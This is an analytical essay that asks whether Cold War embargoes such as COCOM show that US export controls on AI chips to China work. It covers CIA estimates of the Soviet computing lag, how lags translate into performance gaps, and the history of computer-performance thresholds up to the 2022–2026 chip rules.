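# Cold War technology embargoes as evidence on whether AI chip export controls work

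## The embargoes, the chip controls and the inference between them

An export control forbids the sale of a listed good or technology to certain buyers without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and to the tools for making those chips, to keep both from China. This aim is called denial, as distinct from punishing a country or bargaining with it.

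The chip controls are four years old, and observers disagree about their effects so far. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, called them largely a failure from the first day. Two months later, historian Chris Miller's *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, credited them with a commanding US lead in AI hardware. Both supporters and critics therefore turn to older cases that have run their course. The longest is the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc. (An embargo is a lasting set of export controls aimed at one country or bloc.) Others are the US controls on commercial satellites and the sanctions on the Chinese company Huawei.

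### COCOM and its successor

The United States and its allies ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). They set up the committee in 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the US Congress passed the Export Control Act. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies (but not Iceland) and Japan. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to seventeen.

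COCOM had no treaty, and Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes it as a gentlemen's agreement, a form that suited governments anxious to play down their discrimination against Soviet-bloc trade. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate three lists of banned goods, covering weapons, nuclear items, and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The dual-use list included computers, software, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. Each government enforced the lists through its own licensing office, and a member that wanted an exception to sell a listed item generally needed the consent of all the others.

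The lists were not always well chosen. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that the early lists included typewriters. They add that only the United States controlled re-exports, meaning the resale of a good by its first foreign buyer.

China came under a separate and harsher arrangement called ChinCom. A 1952 CIA memo, quoted by Galeev and Sastry, described controls on China as a significantly different problem from controls on the rest of the Soviet bloc. The West was preparing for a long competition with the Soviet Union, another superpower, whereas it imposed the stricter embargo on China as punishment for its part in the Korean War. The stricter treatment lasted until 1957, when Britain and then most other members dropped it. Chinese discussions of today's chip controls tend to refer to ChinCom, while American ones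 mostly refer to the Soviet case. The two precedents bear on different questions, since an embargo meant as punishment can hurt its target without holding back any particular technology.

COCOM's members disbanded it in 1994. Two years later a larger group of countries founded the Wassenaar Arrangement, which also covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. It now has 42 participants, including Russia. It has no target countries and does not require members to refuse any sale. The United States therefore had no standing body like COCOM to call on when it began to restrict chip exports to China.

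### What AI chips are and who makes them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which the American company Nvidia introduced in 1999 for computer games. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what was in a photograph (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). Nvidia then shifted its investment towards AI.

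A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, a developer has the model predict the next piece of a text, measures the error, changes each number slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the process across an enormous body of writing. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition that many chips can share, so thousands of linked chips can finish in weeks or months what would take a single chip centuries. Answering one request takes far less calculation than training, but a popular service handles so many requests that it also ties up many chips. This processing capacity is usually called compute.

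US officials had reason to care about compute in 2022 because researchers had observed that larger training runs yield more capable models, a pattern known as scaling laws. If the pattern continued, Miller explains, a country without the best chips would struggle to develop advanced AI and to use it widely.

Few companies can supply these chips. Nvidia and its American rival AMD design them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that comes mainly from South Korea. The most advanced manufacturing tools come from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. They include extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip, cost over $100 million each and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Steps such as making these machines are chokepoints, meaning that only a few firms can perform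 them and the controls can reach all of those firms. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, and its domestic manufacturer is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

### US controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The campaign against Chinese chipmaking began before the controls on AI chips. From 2018 the United States pressed the Netherlands to keep EUV machines from SMIC. By Miller's account, SMIC would otherwise have received its first one in 2019. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, required licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and restricted the sale of advanced chipmaking tools. Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar limits on tools.

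BIS had defined the restricted chips by their performance, and Nvidia responded with modified versions that fell just outside the definition. A revision announced in October 2023 restricted those versions too. Greenberg Traurig's legal note *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that, since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if it takes delivery in another country. Nvidia then introduced the H20, a weaker chip that met the new limits. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools. It also added 140 organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US rules bar exporters from supplying with specified items without a licence.

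In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into tiers with different access to AI chips. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration also changed its policy on individual chips more than once. It halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its policy on such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*,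 2026). The US government takes a 25 per cent share through a tariff, which the chips incur when they pass through the United States on their way from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to China.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were nevertheless sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing, which wants to reduce its dependence on US technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped, without giving a reason. Beijing's import limits complicate any comparison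 with COCOM, because a shortage of US chips in China may now reflect Chinese policy as well as US controls.

While the administration loosened controls on H200 sales, it tightened other routes. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance that the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China still applied. A larger change took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then a Chinese company could use restricted chips by renting time on them in a data centre abroad, without importing any. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is meant to close this route.

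*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the equivalent of 760 H200s, with linked data centres counted together. Operators that already served such customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of illegal diversion to forbidden buyers. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from that requirement if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

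Congress may go further. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three export control measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the step as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a slate of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations (Chatham House, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining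 chip*, 2026). The defence bill was still awaiting passage in early December.

### The argument from past embargoes

People who cite COCOM in favour of the chip controls seldom spell out their reasoning. It has roughly this form:

1. A past embargo achieved a certain result. In the case of COCOM, the result usually meant is that the Soviet bloc stayed years behind the West in computing.
2. The embargo achieved this because certain conditions held, such as cooperation among the countries able to supply the goods.
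3. Those conditions hold now for China and AI chips.
4. So the chip controls will achieve a similar result.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what counts as a result. The second is a causal claim, and the Soviet bloc's lag during the embargo is not enough to establish it, because a badly run economy could have caused the same lag. Only the third premise is about the present, so someone can accept everything supporters say about the Cold War and still reject their conclusion.

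Galeev and Sastry write that COCOM worked "for all intents and purposes", despite smuggling and quarrels among its members. But they think conditions then were nearly ideal and doubt that the United States has such conditions today. China can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals, sells its technology abroad and recruits foreign engineers, all on a scale the Soviet Union never managed.

Lind and Mastanduno are more pessimistic about the same history. They think COCOM was porous and that restricting technology is harder now, because China is better than the Soviet Union was at using the technology it obtains and because US partners have more trade with China to lose. If controls leaked and strained alliances under the easier conditions of the Cold War, they argue, controls should do worse today.

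Other critics use the same form of argument as the supporters but start from a failure. They argue that a past control backfired because of certain conditions, and that the chip controls will backfire because those conditions hold now. One such critic is the technology policy analyst James Lewis, who argues in *H200* that US controls on computers, satellites and encryption made American companies lose their markets and encouraged foreign competitors. He predicts that chip controls will leave China with a stronger AI and chip industry. Lewis concedes that a few controls succeeded, such as those protecting designs for parts of military jet engines. Because he picked his cases as examples of failure, they can show that controls sometimes backfire but not how often.

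Casting doubt on the supporters' conclusion also does not prove the critics' conclusion. If a condition that helped COCOM is missing today, the Cold War record gives less reason to expect the chip controls to succeed. They could still succeed for other reasons, for instance because ASML's monopoly gives the Dutch and US governments leverage over advanced chipmaking.

Miller concludes from the present controls, rather than from COCOM, that they have given the United States a lead that may not last. Writing in July 2025, before the United States allowed sales of the H200 to China, Miller found that the limits on tools had greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking and that Chinese companies had almost no share of the market for AI data centres abroad. Yet Chinese AI models were nearly as good as American ones. In Miller's view, how long the hardware lead lasts will depend on how fast China can expand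 its chip production and how many chips it can smuggle in.

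## What counts as an embargo working

The argument from past embargoes begins with the claim that an embargo achieved some result. Governments usually hope for several results at once, and two people who agree that an embargo worked may have different ones in mind. An embargo can aim at:

- preventing the target from getting a capability for as long as the controls last
- delaying the capability, so that the target gets it later than it otherwise would have
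- limiting quantity, so that the target has some of the goods but too few for wide use
- raising cost, so that the target gets the goods or a substitute but spends more money, time or skilled labour on them.

Officials often don't distinguish between these aims. In September 2022, the month before the first controls on AI chips, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries, and even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities", in a speech that Lind and Mastanduno quote. Degrading a capability could mean preventing, delaying or limiting it. Someone checking in 2026 whether the controls had done what Sullivan wanted would first have to choose one of these meanings.

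### One embargo, different verdicts

Soviet supercomputing shows how much the verdict on an embargo can depend on what counts as working. The first commercial American supercomputer, the Cray-1, reached a customer in 1976. Ten years later the Soviet Union still had no machine in that class, according to the CIA's *Soviet Quest for Supercomputing Capabilities* (1986). If the measure is whether the Soviets had such machines, the West got what it wanted for a decade, regardless of whether the embargo was the reason.

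Weapons designers use supercomputers to model a design before they build it. Soviet designers lacked supercomputers and could not do this well, so they ran more physical tests, employed larger engineering teams, took longer, spent more, and sometimes settled for a weapon that performed worse. These substitutes succeeded in some fields, and the CIA gave the example of the reentry vehicle, the part of a missile that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere. In other fields, the lack of computing severely hindered progress.

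Missile guidance followed a similar pattern. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes how Soviet engineers made up for unreliable electronics by putting three computers on each intercontinental missile, while the American Minuteman and MX missiles each had one. Individual computers failed in flight tests, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because of the onboard computer system as a whole.

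The same assessment found that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its high-priority military and civilian projects. Everyone else, including its Eastern European allies, faced shortages, which the CIA expected to seriously hinder the modernisation of Soviet industry. The embargo could be called a success if the goal was to limit the quantity of computers, but COCOM's purpose was military, and the Soviet military had priority for the computers available.

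Evidence on cost comes from a panel that the US National Academies, a group of scientific advisory bodies, set up in the mid-1980s to review export controls. Its report, *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, cites intelligence estimates that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for dual-use technology they bought illegally and met only about a third of their requirements each year. The panel concluded that controls slowed Soviet purchases and made them more expensive but rarely stopped them. *The Nature of the Problem*, also from the National Academies, points out that a country that cannot use Western results must also pay for its own research, including the dead ends. In the Fortune article *The Soviet Lag in High-Tech Defense*, Gannes (1985) warned that falling behind in microelectronics could force Moscow to shift vastly more resources from the civilian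 economy to the military.

The US Defense Department tried to estimate these costs in 1985. Its experts reviewed about 2,000 licence applications, most of them refused, for exports to the Soviet bloc, and picked out 79 that involved militarily important technology. They estimated that approving those exports would have saved the Soviet Union between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over 13 years, and forced the United States and its NATO allies to spend slightly more than that to keep up. The National Academies panel gave these figures little weight. The experts had assumed that refusing a licence kept the technology out of Soviet hands, without checking whether the Soviets could get it elsewhere or make use of it. The panel asked for the underlying data but did not receive it. At best, the estimate is an upper limit on what those 79 refusals cost the Soviet Union.

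Lind and Mastanduno judge COCOM as a whole by two standards. They write that it clearly failed to stop the Soviet Union from becoming and remaining a military equal, since Soviet forces threatened NATO for four decades. They are less sure whether it achieved the more modest goal of keeping a Western lead in military technology. The lead existed, and they think controls plausibly contributed to it when governments coordinated well.

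They cite two Cold War judgements in support. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to a US lead of about two to five years. Philip Hanson, in a 1981 study of technology trade with the Soviet Union, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay them. Both are verdicts about delay, and neither isolates what the embargo added. Mountain's two to five years is the size of the whole lead. If the Soviets would have been a year behind without any controls, the controls were worth one to four years, and Mountain was in any case assessing a programme that he had run. (The CIA reported in 1982 that weak enforcement had since let the Soviets narrow the lead in military uses of integrated circuits faster than expected.)

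The CIA's 1986 study of supercomputers comes closer to isolating the embargo's effect because it compares Soviet development with and without the embargo. The CIA estimated that unrestricted access to Western supercomputer technology might cut Soviet development time in half. The estimate is a tentative forecast about one product.

### Measuring a lag in years

To say how far behind the Soviet Union was, analysts needed a unit, and the usual one was years. The CIA's 1985 assessment took a type of computer product, found the year in which an American company first delivered it, found the year in which a Soviet factory first delivered a civilian product that did the same job, and subtracted. The difference is the lag. It varied a good deal from one technology to another:

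| Technology | US lead in years, about 1984 |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 |
| Small (16-bit) minicomputers | 4 to 6 |
| Large software systems | 5 to 10 |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 |

Another CIA report, *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985), put the overall Soviet lag in hardware at four to ten years. But an overall range can mislead, because the parts of a computer depend on each other. In many applications, a fast processor helps little if the disks can't supply data quickly enough. Western engineers told the CIA that slow disks would severely hamper any Soviet system above about 5 million operations per second. For applications that relied on disks in this way, the ten-year lag in disks mattered more than the five-year lag in processors.

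First deliveries are a convenient measure because catalogues, trade fairs and technical journals reveal them, but this measure gives a factory's first working unit the same weight as its ten-thousandth. The CIA warned that the US lead would be at least several years longer if it could count volume and quality. For mainframes it put the difference at about four years, so the typical Soviet user was 11 or 12 years behind rather than seven or eight. Minicomputers were scarcer still. In 1979 Soviet officials hoped to be making 1,000 a year of their main series by 1982. At the end of 1981 the American company DEC had almost 100,000 of its equivalent machines installed worldwide.

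A second drawback is that subtracting dates gives a lag only for products the Soviets had already matched. For the others, the CIA could give only a minimum. It did not expect a Soviet supercomputer before 1985, which made that lag at least nine years. An average over the matched products would leave out the cases in which denial had lasted longest.

### Counting computers and computing power

Another way to judge an embargo is to measure how much of a technology a country has, rather than how many years it lags. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that Soviet factories made about 800 computers in 1970, while American ones made about 16,000. Between 1955 and 1969, the totals were about 5,200 Soviet computers and 90,000 American ones. By these figures, the Soviet Union made one computer for every 17 to 20 made in the United States. Comparing the dates of first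 deliveries would not reveal this gap.

Counting machines is also a flawed measure, because it treats weak and strong computers alike. The CIA believed that the Soviets had built between five and ten Elbrus scientific computers each year since 1979. Cray, the leading American maker of supercomputers, delivered an average of seven a year between 1976 and 1984, so the two were about even by count. But the CIA did not consider the Elbrus a supercomputer, and most of those delivered seem to have had only one of the ten processors the design allowed.

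A better measure is therefore a country's stock of computing power, which is the combined speed of all the machines in use. A 1986 CIA memorandum put the Soviet stock of general-purpose computing at about 10 per cent of the American stock, and the Soviet stock of scientific computing at about 1 per cent. One Western supercomputer would have increased Soviet scientific computing by 10 to 100 per cent.

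The same machine would have added between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the American stock. So a single leak can matter a great deal when the target has very little of something. Even if an embargo stopped 95 per cent of attempted supercomputer purchases, the one in twenty that succeeded might have doubled what Soviet scientists had to work with. That would depend on whether they could keep the machine running and find software for it.

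### Turning a lag into a performance gap

A lag in years does not show how much worse the target's machines are. That depends on how fast the best machines are improving. If their performance doubles every *T* years, a country that is *L* years behind has machines slower by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*)

With a doubling every two years, a six-year lag contains three doublings, and the leader's machines are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as fast. Other combinations give very different results:

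| Performance doubles every | 3-year lag | 6-year lag | 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | 64 times | 1,024 times |
| 2 years | 2.8 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| 3 years | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times |

The CIA's 1986 figures for supercomputing are roughly consistent with speed doubling every two years. The agency put the Soviet lag at about ten years and said that Western scientific computers were at least 20 times as fast as the best Soviet ones. Doubling every two years for ten years gives a factor of 32. A factor of exactly 20 would imply doubling about every 2.3 years.

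The formula also shows why the performance gap can grow while the lag stays constant. Suppose performance doubles every two years and the target is always six years behind, so the leader's best machine is always eight times as fast as the target's. When the leader's machine runs at 8 units, the target's runs at 1, a difference of 7. Six years later the leader has 64 and the target 8, a difference of 56. After another six years the figures are 512 and 64, a difference of 448.

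An embargoed country has to improve as quickly as the leader just to keep the gap from widening. According to the trade publication Tech Monitor, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences admitted that increasing the capacity of the Soviet electronics industry fivefold by 1995 would only maintain the existing lag.

Yet in the same example the target's machines become 64 times as fast in twelve years. Which figure matters depends on what the computers are used for. Some tasks need a fixed amount of computing. Once a country has enough to design a certain warhead, it can do so however far ahead the leader has moved. For these tasks, a constant lag causes only a constant delay. In other tasks the two sides compete directly, as when one side's missile defence has to keep up with the other's missiles, and the ratio between the two sides' computing power matters more. The CIA had the fixed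 kind in mind when it noted that the Soviets would make rapid absolute progress even if the gap held or widened. It expected that in ten to 15 years the top Soviet institutes would have equipment comparable to that of the best American laboratories in 1986.

An embargo that keeps a country from doing a fixed task also tends to end up only delaying it, because the technology gets cheaper. The CIA thought it possible that, within the same 10 to 15 years, desktop computers costing under $10,000 would match the supercomputers of 1986, and that nobody could keep them out of the Soviet Union.

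### Which measure suits AI chips

For AI, the most useful measure is the stock of computing power, or total compute. Many chips can share the work of training, so developers can make up for slower chips, within limits, by using more of them. Doing so uses more electricity, and linking more chips wastes some of their capacity. The threshold in the US remote access rule already applies to the combined compute of linked data centres. One smuggled AI chip also matters far less to China than one supercomputer would have mattered to the Soviet Union. Smuggling must involve many thousands of chips before it changes what a large developer can train.

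A country can lag by different amounts in chips, total compute and models at the same time. The invented figures below show how.

Suppose the speed of the best chips doubles every two years, and the target's best chips are a quarter as fast as the leader's. The target is then four years behind in chip speed. If it also has half as many chips as the leader, its total compute is an eighth of the leader's. But the leader's total compute grows faster than its chip speed, because the leader keeps buying more chips as well as better ones. If that total doubles every year, the leader had an eighth of its current compute three years ago, so the target is three years behind in total compute.

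Training methods improve too. Suppose they halve the compute needed to train a model of a given quality each year, both countries learn of new methods at once, and both devote the same share of their compute to their best model. Eighteen months ago, the leader had about 35% of its present compute. The best model it could train then now takes about 35% as much compute to train, so a country with an eighth of the leader's present compute can train that model today. The target has that much, so its models are 18 months behind. If new methods took three years to reach the target, its models would be three years behind.

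The controls could therefore have greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking while Chinese models were nearly as good as American ones, as Chris Miller found in 2025. Critics who judge the controls by the best Chinese model are asking whether they prevented or delayed a capability, while supporters who point to the number of chips are asking about quantity, which also matters after training. With an eighth of the compute, the target in the example could answer only about an eighth as many requests with a model of the same size and efficiency, and its researchers would have less compute for experiments.

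## Deciding which computers to control

Governments embargo computers because they worry about what an adversary could do with them, such as designing a better missile. Licensing officers can't assess that risk separately for every sale, so governments choose a formula that gives each computer a score and require a licence for any computer that scores above a threshold.

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the US Commerce and Defense departments, set out three conditions under which such a threshold makes sense:

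- Some problem important to national security requires a powerful computer.
- Some country of concern has the scientific and military means to make use of the answer.
- Governments can keep such computers from that country at a tolerable cost.

They thought that all three conditions held during the Cold War. In 1995 they thought the conditions still held, but less strongly.

### COCOM's processing data rate

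In the 1980s COCOM scored computers by their processing data rate, which is roughly the number of bits (binary digits) that a machine handles each second. Hong Kong, then under British rule, printed the formula in its *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* (1988). For arithmetic on whole numbers it is

(0.85*a* + 0.15*m* + 0.55*n*) / (0.85*A* + 0.15*M*)

*a* and *m* are the lengths in bits of the add and multiply instructions, *n* is the length of the shortest numbers the machine works on (but at least 16 bits), and *A* and *M* are the times an addition and a multiplication take. The formula weights additions far more heavily than multiplications. A similar formula covered floating-point arithmetic, which scientists use for very large and very small numbers, and the higher of the two results counted.

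A hypothetical machine has 32-bit instructions, works on 16-bit numbers, adds in 0.5 microseconds and multiplies in 2.5 microseconds. The formula's numerator is 40.8 bits and its denominator is 0.8 microseconds, so the machine's rate is 51 million bits per second.

COCOM's rules of January 1985 sorted computers into bands by this rate (Mann, 1985, *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*). Between 5 and 15 million bits per second, each government could generally decide for itself. Between 28 and 48 million, the other members had 30 days to review the sale, but were supposed to look favourably on sales to suitable civilian buyers. At 48 million and above, any member could veto the sale. The Pentagon called this threshold the "red line". Commerce Department officials replied that COCOM had explicitly rejected any red line, though they agreed that one existed in practice.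 The invented machine would fall just inside the band where any member could veto the sale.

### Millions of theoretical operations per second

The data rate did not suit machines with many processors, and in 1990 COCOM adopted a new measure called composite theoretical performance. Its unit is the Mtops, or a million theoretical operations per second. The score of a single processor is

*R* × (1/3 + *W*/96)

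where *R* is the number of operations it performs per second, in millions, and *W* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A processor that works on 64-bit numbers keeps its full *R*, while one that works on 32-bit numbers keeps two thirds. If several processors share a memory, the fastest counts in full and each of the others counts for 75 per cent.

The Cray C90, a leading American supercomputer of the early 1990s, scored 21,125 Mtops with 16 processors. Under the 75 per cent rule, 16 identical processors count as 1 + 15 × 0.75 = 12.25 processors, so each C90 processor scored about 1,725 Mtops.

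The threshold rose quickly. In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed to treat any computer of 195 Mtops or more as a supercomputer, which needed special security safeguards. The Bureau of Export Administration (1994), the forerunner of BIS, raised the figure to 1,500. The bureau's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) dropped the word "supercomputer" and sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer. South Korea and Poland could buy machines of up to 10,000 Mtops without an individual licence. The limit for China, India and Russia was 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The United States continued to deny computers to countries in the last tier, such as Iran and North Korea, which it accused of supporting terrorism.

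A 16-processor C90 was far above the licensing threshold for China. As an example of a machine below the threshold, the bureau said an exporter could send a 5,000-Mtops graphics workstation to a civilian buyer in India without applying for a licence. The same workstation was more than three times as powerful as the minimum for a supercomputer under the 1994 rules.

### Total processing performance

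The controls on AI chips use a similar kind of score. The BIS rule of October 2022 scored a chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then in wide use for AI, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so BIS had set both thresholds to catch it.

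Nvidia's modified versions kept their processing speed but had slower links. The A800, for example, was an A100 whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about links, named the score "total processing performance", and added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now falls under the strictest control if it scores

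- at least 4,800, or
- at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92.

Chips in a lower band also need a licence. These score at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more.

The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold. The H20, which Nvidia made in response to the 2023 rule, performs 148 trillion, for a score of 2,368. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. It falls short of the lower band by 32 points on score and by 0.3 on density.

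The formula measures only arithmetic. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H200's processing power but more than 80 per cent of its memory speed, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can answer requests. Goodman and colleagues made the same complaint about the Mtops. Two computers with equal scores could differ greatly in memory, in the speed of their internal connections, or in whether they would fit inside an aircraft, and any of these differences could determine whether a machine was useful for a military task.

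### When ordinary computers pass the threshold

A threshold can fail because ordinary products overtake it. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) described fixed thresholds for supercomputers as obsolete. Makers of office workstations counted as supercomputer companies under the rules. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limits because the company's new products exceeded them.

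Goodman and colleagues tried to replace this bargaining with a test. They asked which computers governments could realistically keep track of, and judged each model by six features:

- its size, since small machines are easier to move and need no special rooms
- its age, since owners resell old machines and the maker loses track of them
- how easily the owner can add processors
- how many units are in use
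- whether the maker sells directly or through dealers
- the price of the cheapest version, which affects how many customers can buy one.

By these criteria, it was clear that a personal computer was uncontrollable and a large Cray controllable. The most powerful uncontrollable computers of 1995 were machines such as the Silicon Graphics Challenge, which held up to 36 processors. A customer could buy a small version for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, then raise it above the licensing threshold by switching it off and inserting more processor boards. The maker might know where the computer was but not how many processors it contained.

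The researchers assumed that a computer of this kind became uncontrollable two years after it went on sale, once a second-hand market had developed. This put the limit of control at about 4,200 Mtops in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997. They expected the limit to pass 16,000 before 2000. A control threshold below that limit would burden exporters without stopping determined buyers.

They then asked practitioners in the US military and weapons laboratories for the least powerful computer that could do each important job. One group of jobs, which included processing radar images and developing acoustic sensors, started at about 7,000 Mtops. Another, which included weather forecasting for military operations, started at about 10,000. A sensible threshold had to be above the limit of control and below the next important group of jobs, which in 1995 meant between about 4,200 and 7,000 Mtops.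 By 1997 the limit of control would have risen past the first group.

Many of the roughly 600 research and testing applications in the study needed less than 1,000 Mtops, which was already too little computing power for governments to control. The researchers concluded that governments could no longer control the computing power needed to design a working nuclear weapon, even though nuclear weapon design had been one of the main reasons for controlling computers.

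The Clinton administration relied heavily on *Building on the Basics* to set its 1996 limits. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 1998 that the study had found control too expensive below 7,000 Mtops, but the study was forecasting conditions in about 1997, not describing those in 1995. The administration had deliberately set the limit for civilian buyers at the performance it expected computers on the open market to reach within two years. The study's forecast implied that this limit would need raising again almost at once. Goodman and colleagues recommended a review every year.

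The test depends a good deal on judgement. Companies' estimates of how many units they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand, and the researchers conceded that some models might escape control after one year instead of two. A follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), used the same method to test whether the three conditions still held. When the Commerce Department announced the study, it reported the finding that the technology was evolving at "an astounding rate".

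AI chips do badly on most of the six features. They are small, and server makers and dealers handle many of the sales. They cost far less than half a million dollars, which Goodman and colleagues considered the most that many university and company departments could spend. Nvidia sells them by the hundred thousand. The chips do better on the number of original suppliers, which is not one of the six features, because few companies can make them.

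Ordinary products have also reached the AI threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, scores about 5,300. The 2023 rule therefore restricted its sale to China, and Nvidia introduced a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers.

### Combining machines below the threshold

Buyers can also get around a threshold by joining several weaker machines that each fall below it. *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (Lawrence 1989), a study for the Commerce Department, gives an example from the rules for China. The rules allowed a data rate of up to 100 million bits per second with a fairly large memory, or up to 155 million with a smaller one. Exporters had to add together the rates of processors that shared a memory, but processors that each had their own memory counted separately.

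Lawrence compared two machines built from the same processor, which had a rate of 88 million bits per second. One machine linked 16 processors, each with its own memory. None of them exceeded 100 million, so the rules did not rule out a licence. The other had two processors that shared a memory. Their combined rate was 88 + 0.75 × 88 = 154 million, which was too fast for the rules' first option, and their memory was too large for the second. The government could therefore have licensed the 16-processor machine but would have refused the weaker two-processor one.

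In the 1990s buyers could achieve something similar by linking ordinary workstations into a cluster. Goodman and colleagues saw little prospect of controlling clusters, since the workstations, network equipment and software were all freely available. But they did not set the threshold by a cluster's combined power, because the networks of the time were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters therefore worked well only on problems that divided into nearly independent parts, such as analysing images, and did poorly on others, such as predicting the weather.

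Networks improved, and the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counted clusters of easily available computers as high-performance computers. In 2006 the United States replaced Mtops with a measure called adjusted peak performance. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gave the spread of clusters as one reason for the change.

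Combining chips is a bigger problem with AI chips, because Nvidia designs them to work together in thousands. The limit on performance density partly addresses this. If a maker cut an H200 into quarters, each piece would score about 4,000 and escape the main threshold, but its density would still be about 19, well above the limit of 5.92. The maker would have to cut the chip into ten pieces to get each one below 1,600, the score at which the density limit starts to apply. A buyer can still combine many chips like the H20, which have both low scores and low density. The remote access rule counts linked chips together, but it applies to rented computing, not to legal purchases of weaker chips.

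### Know-how or equipment

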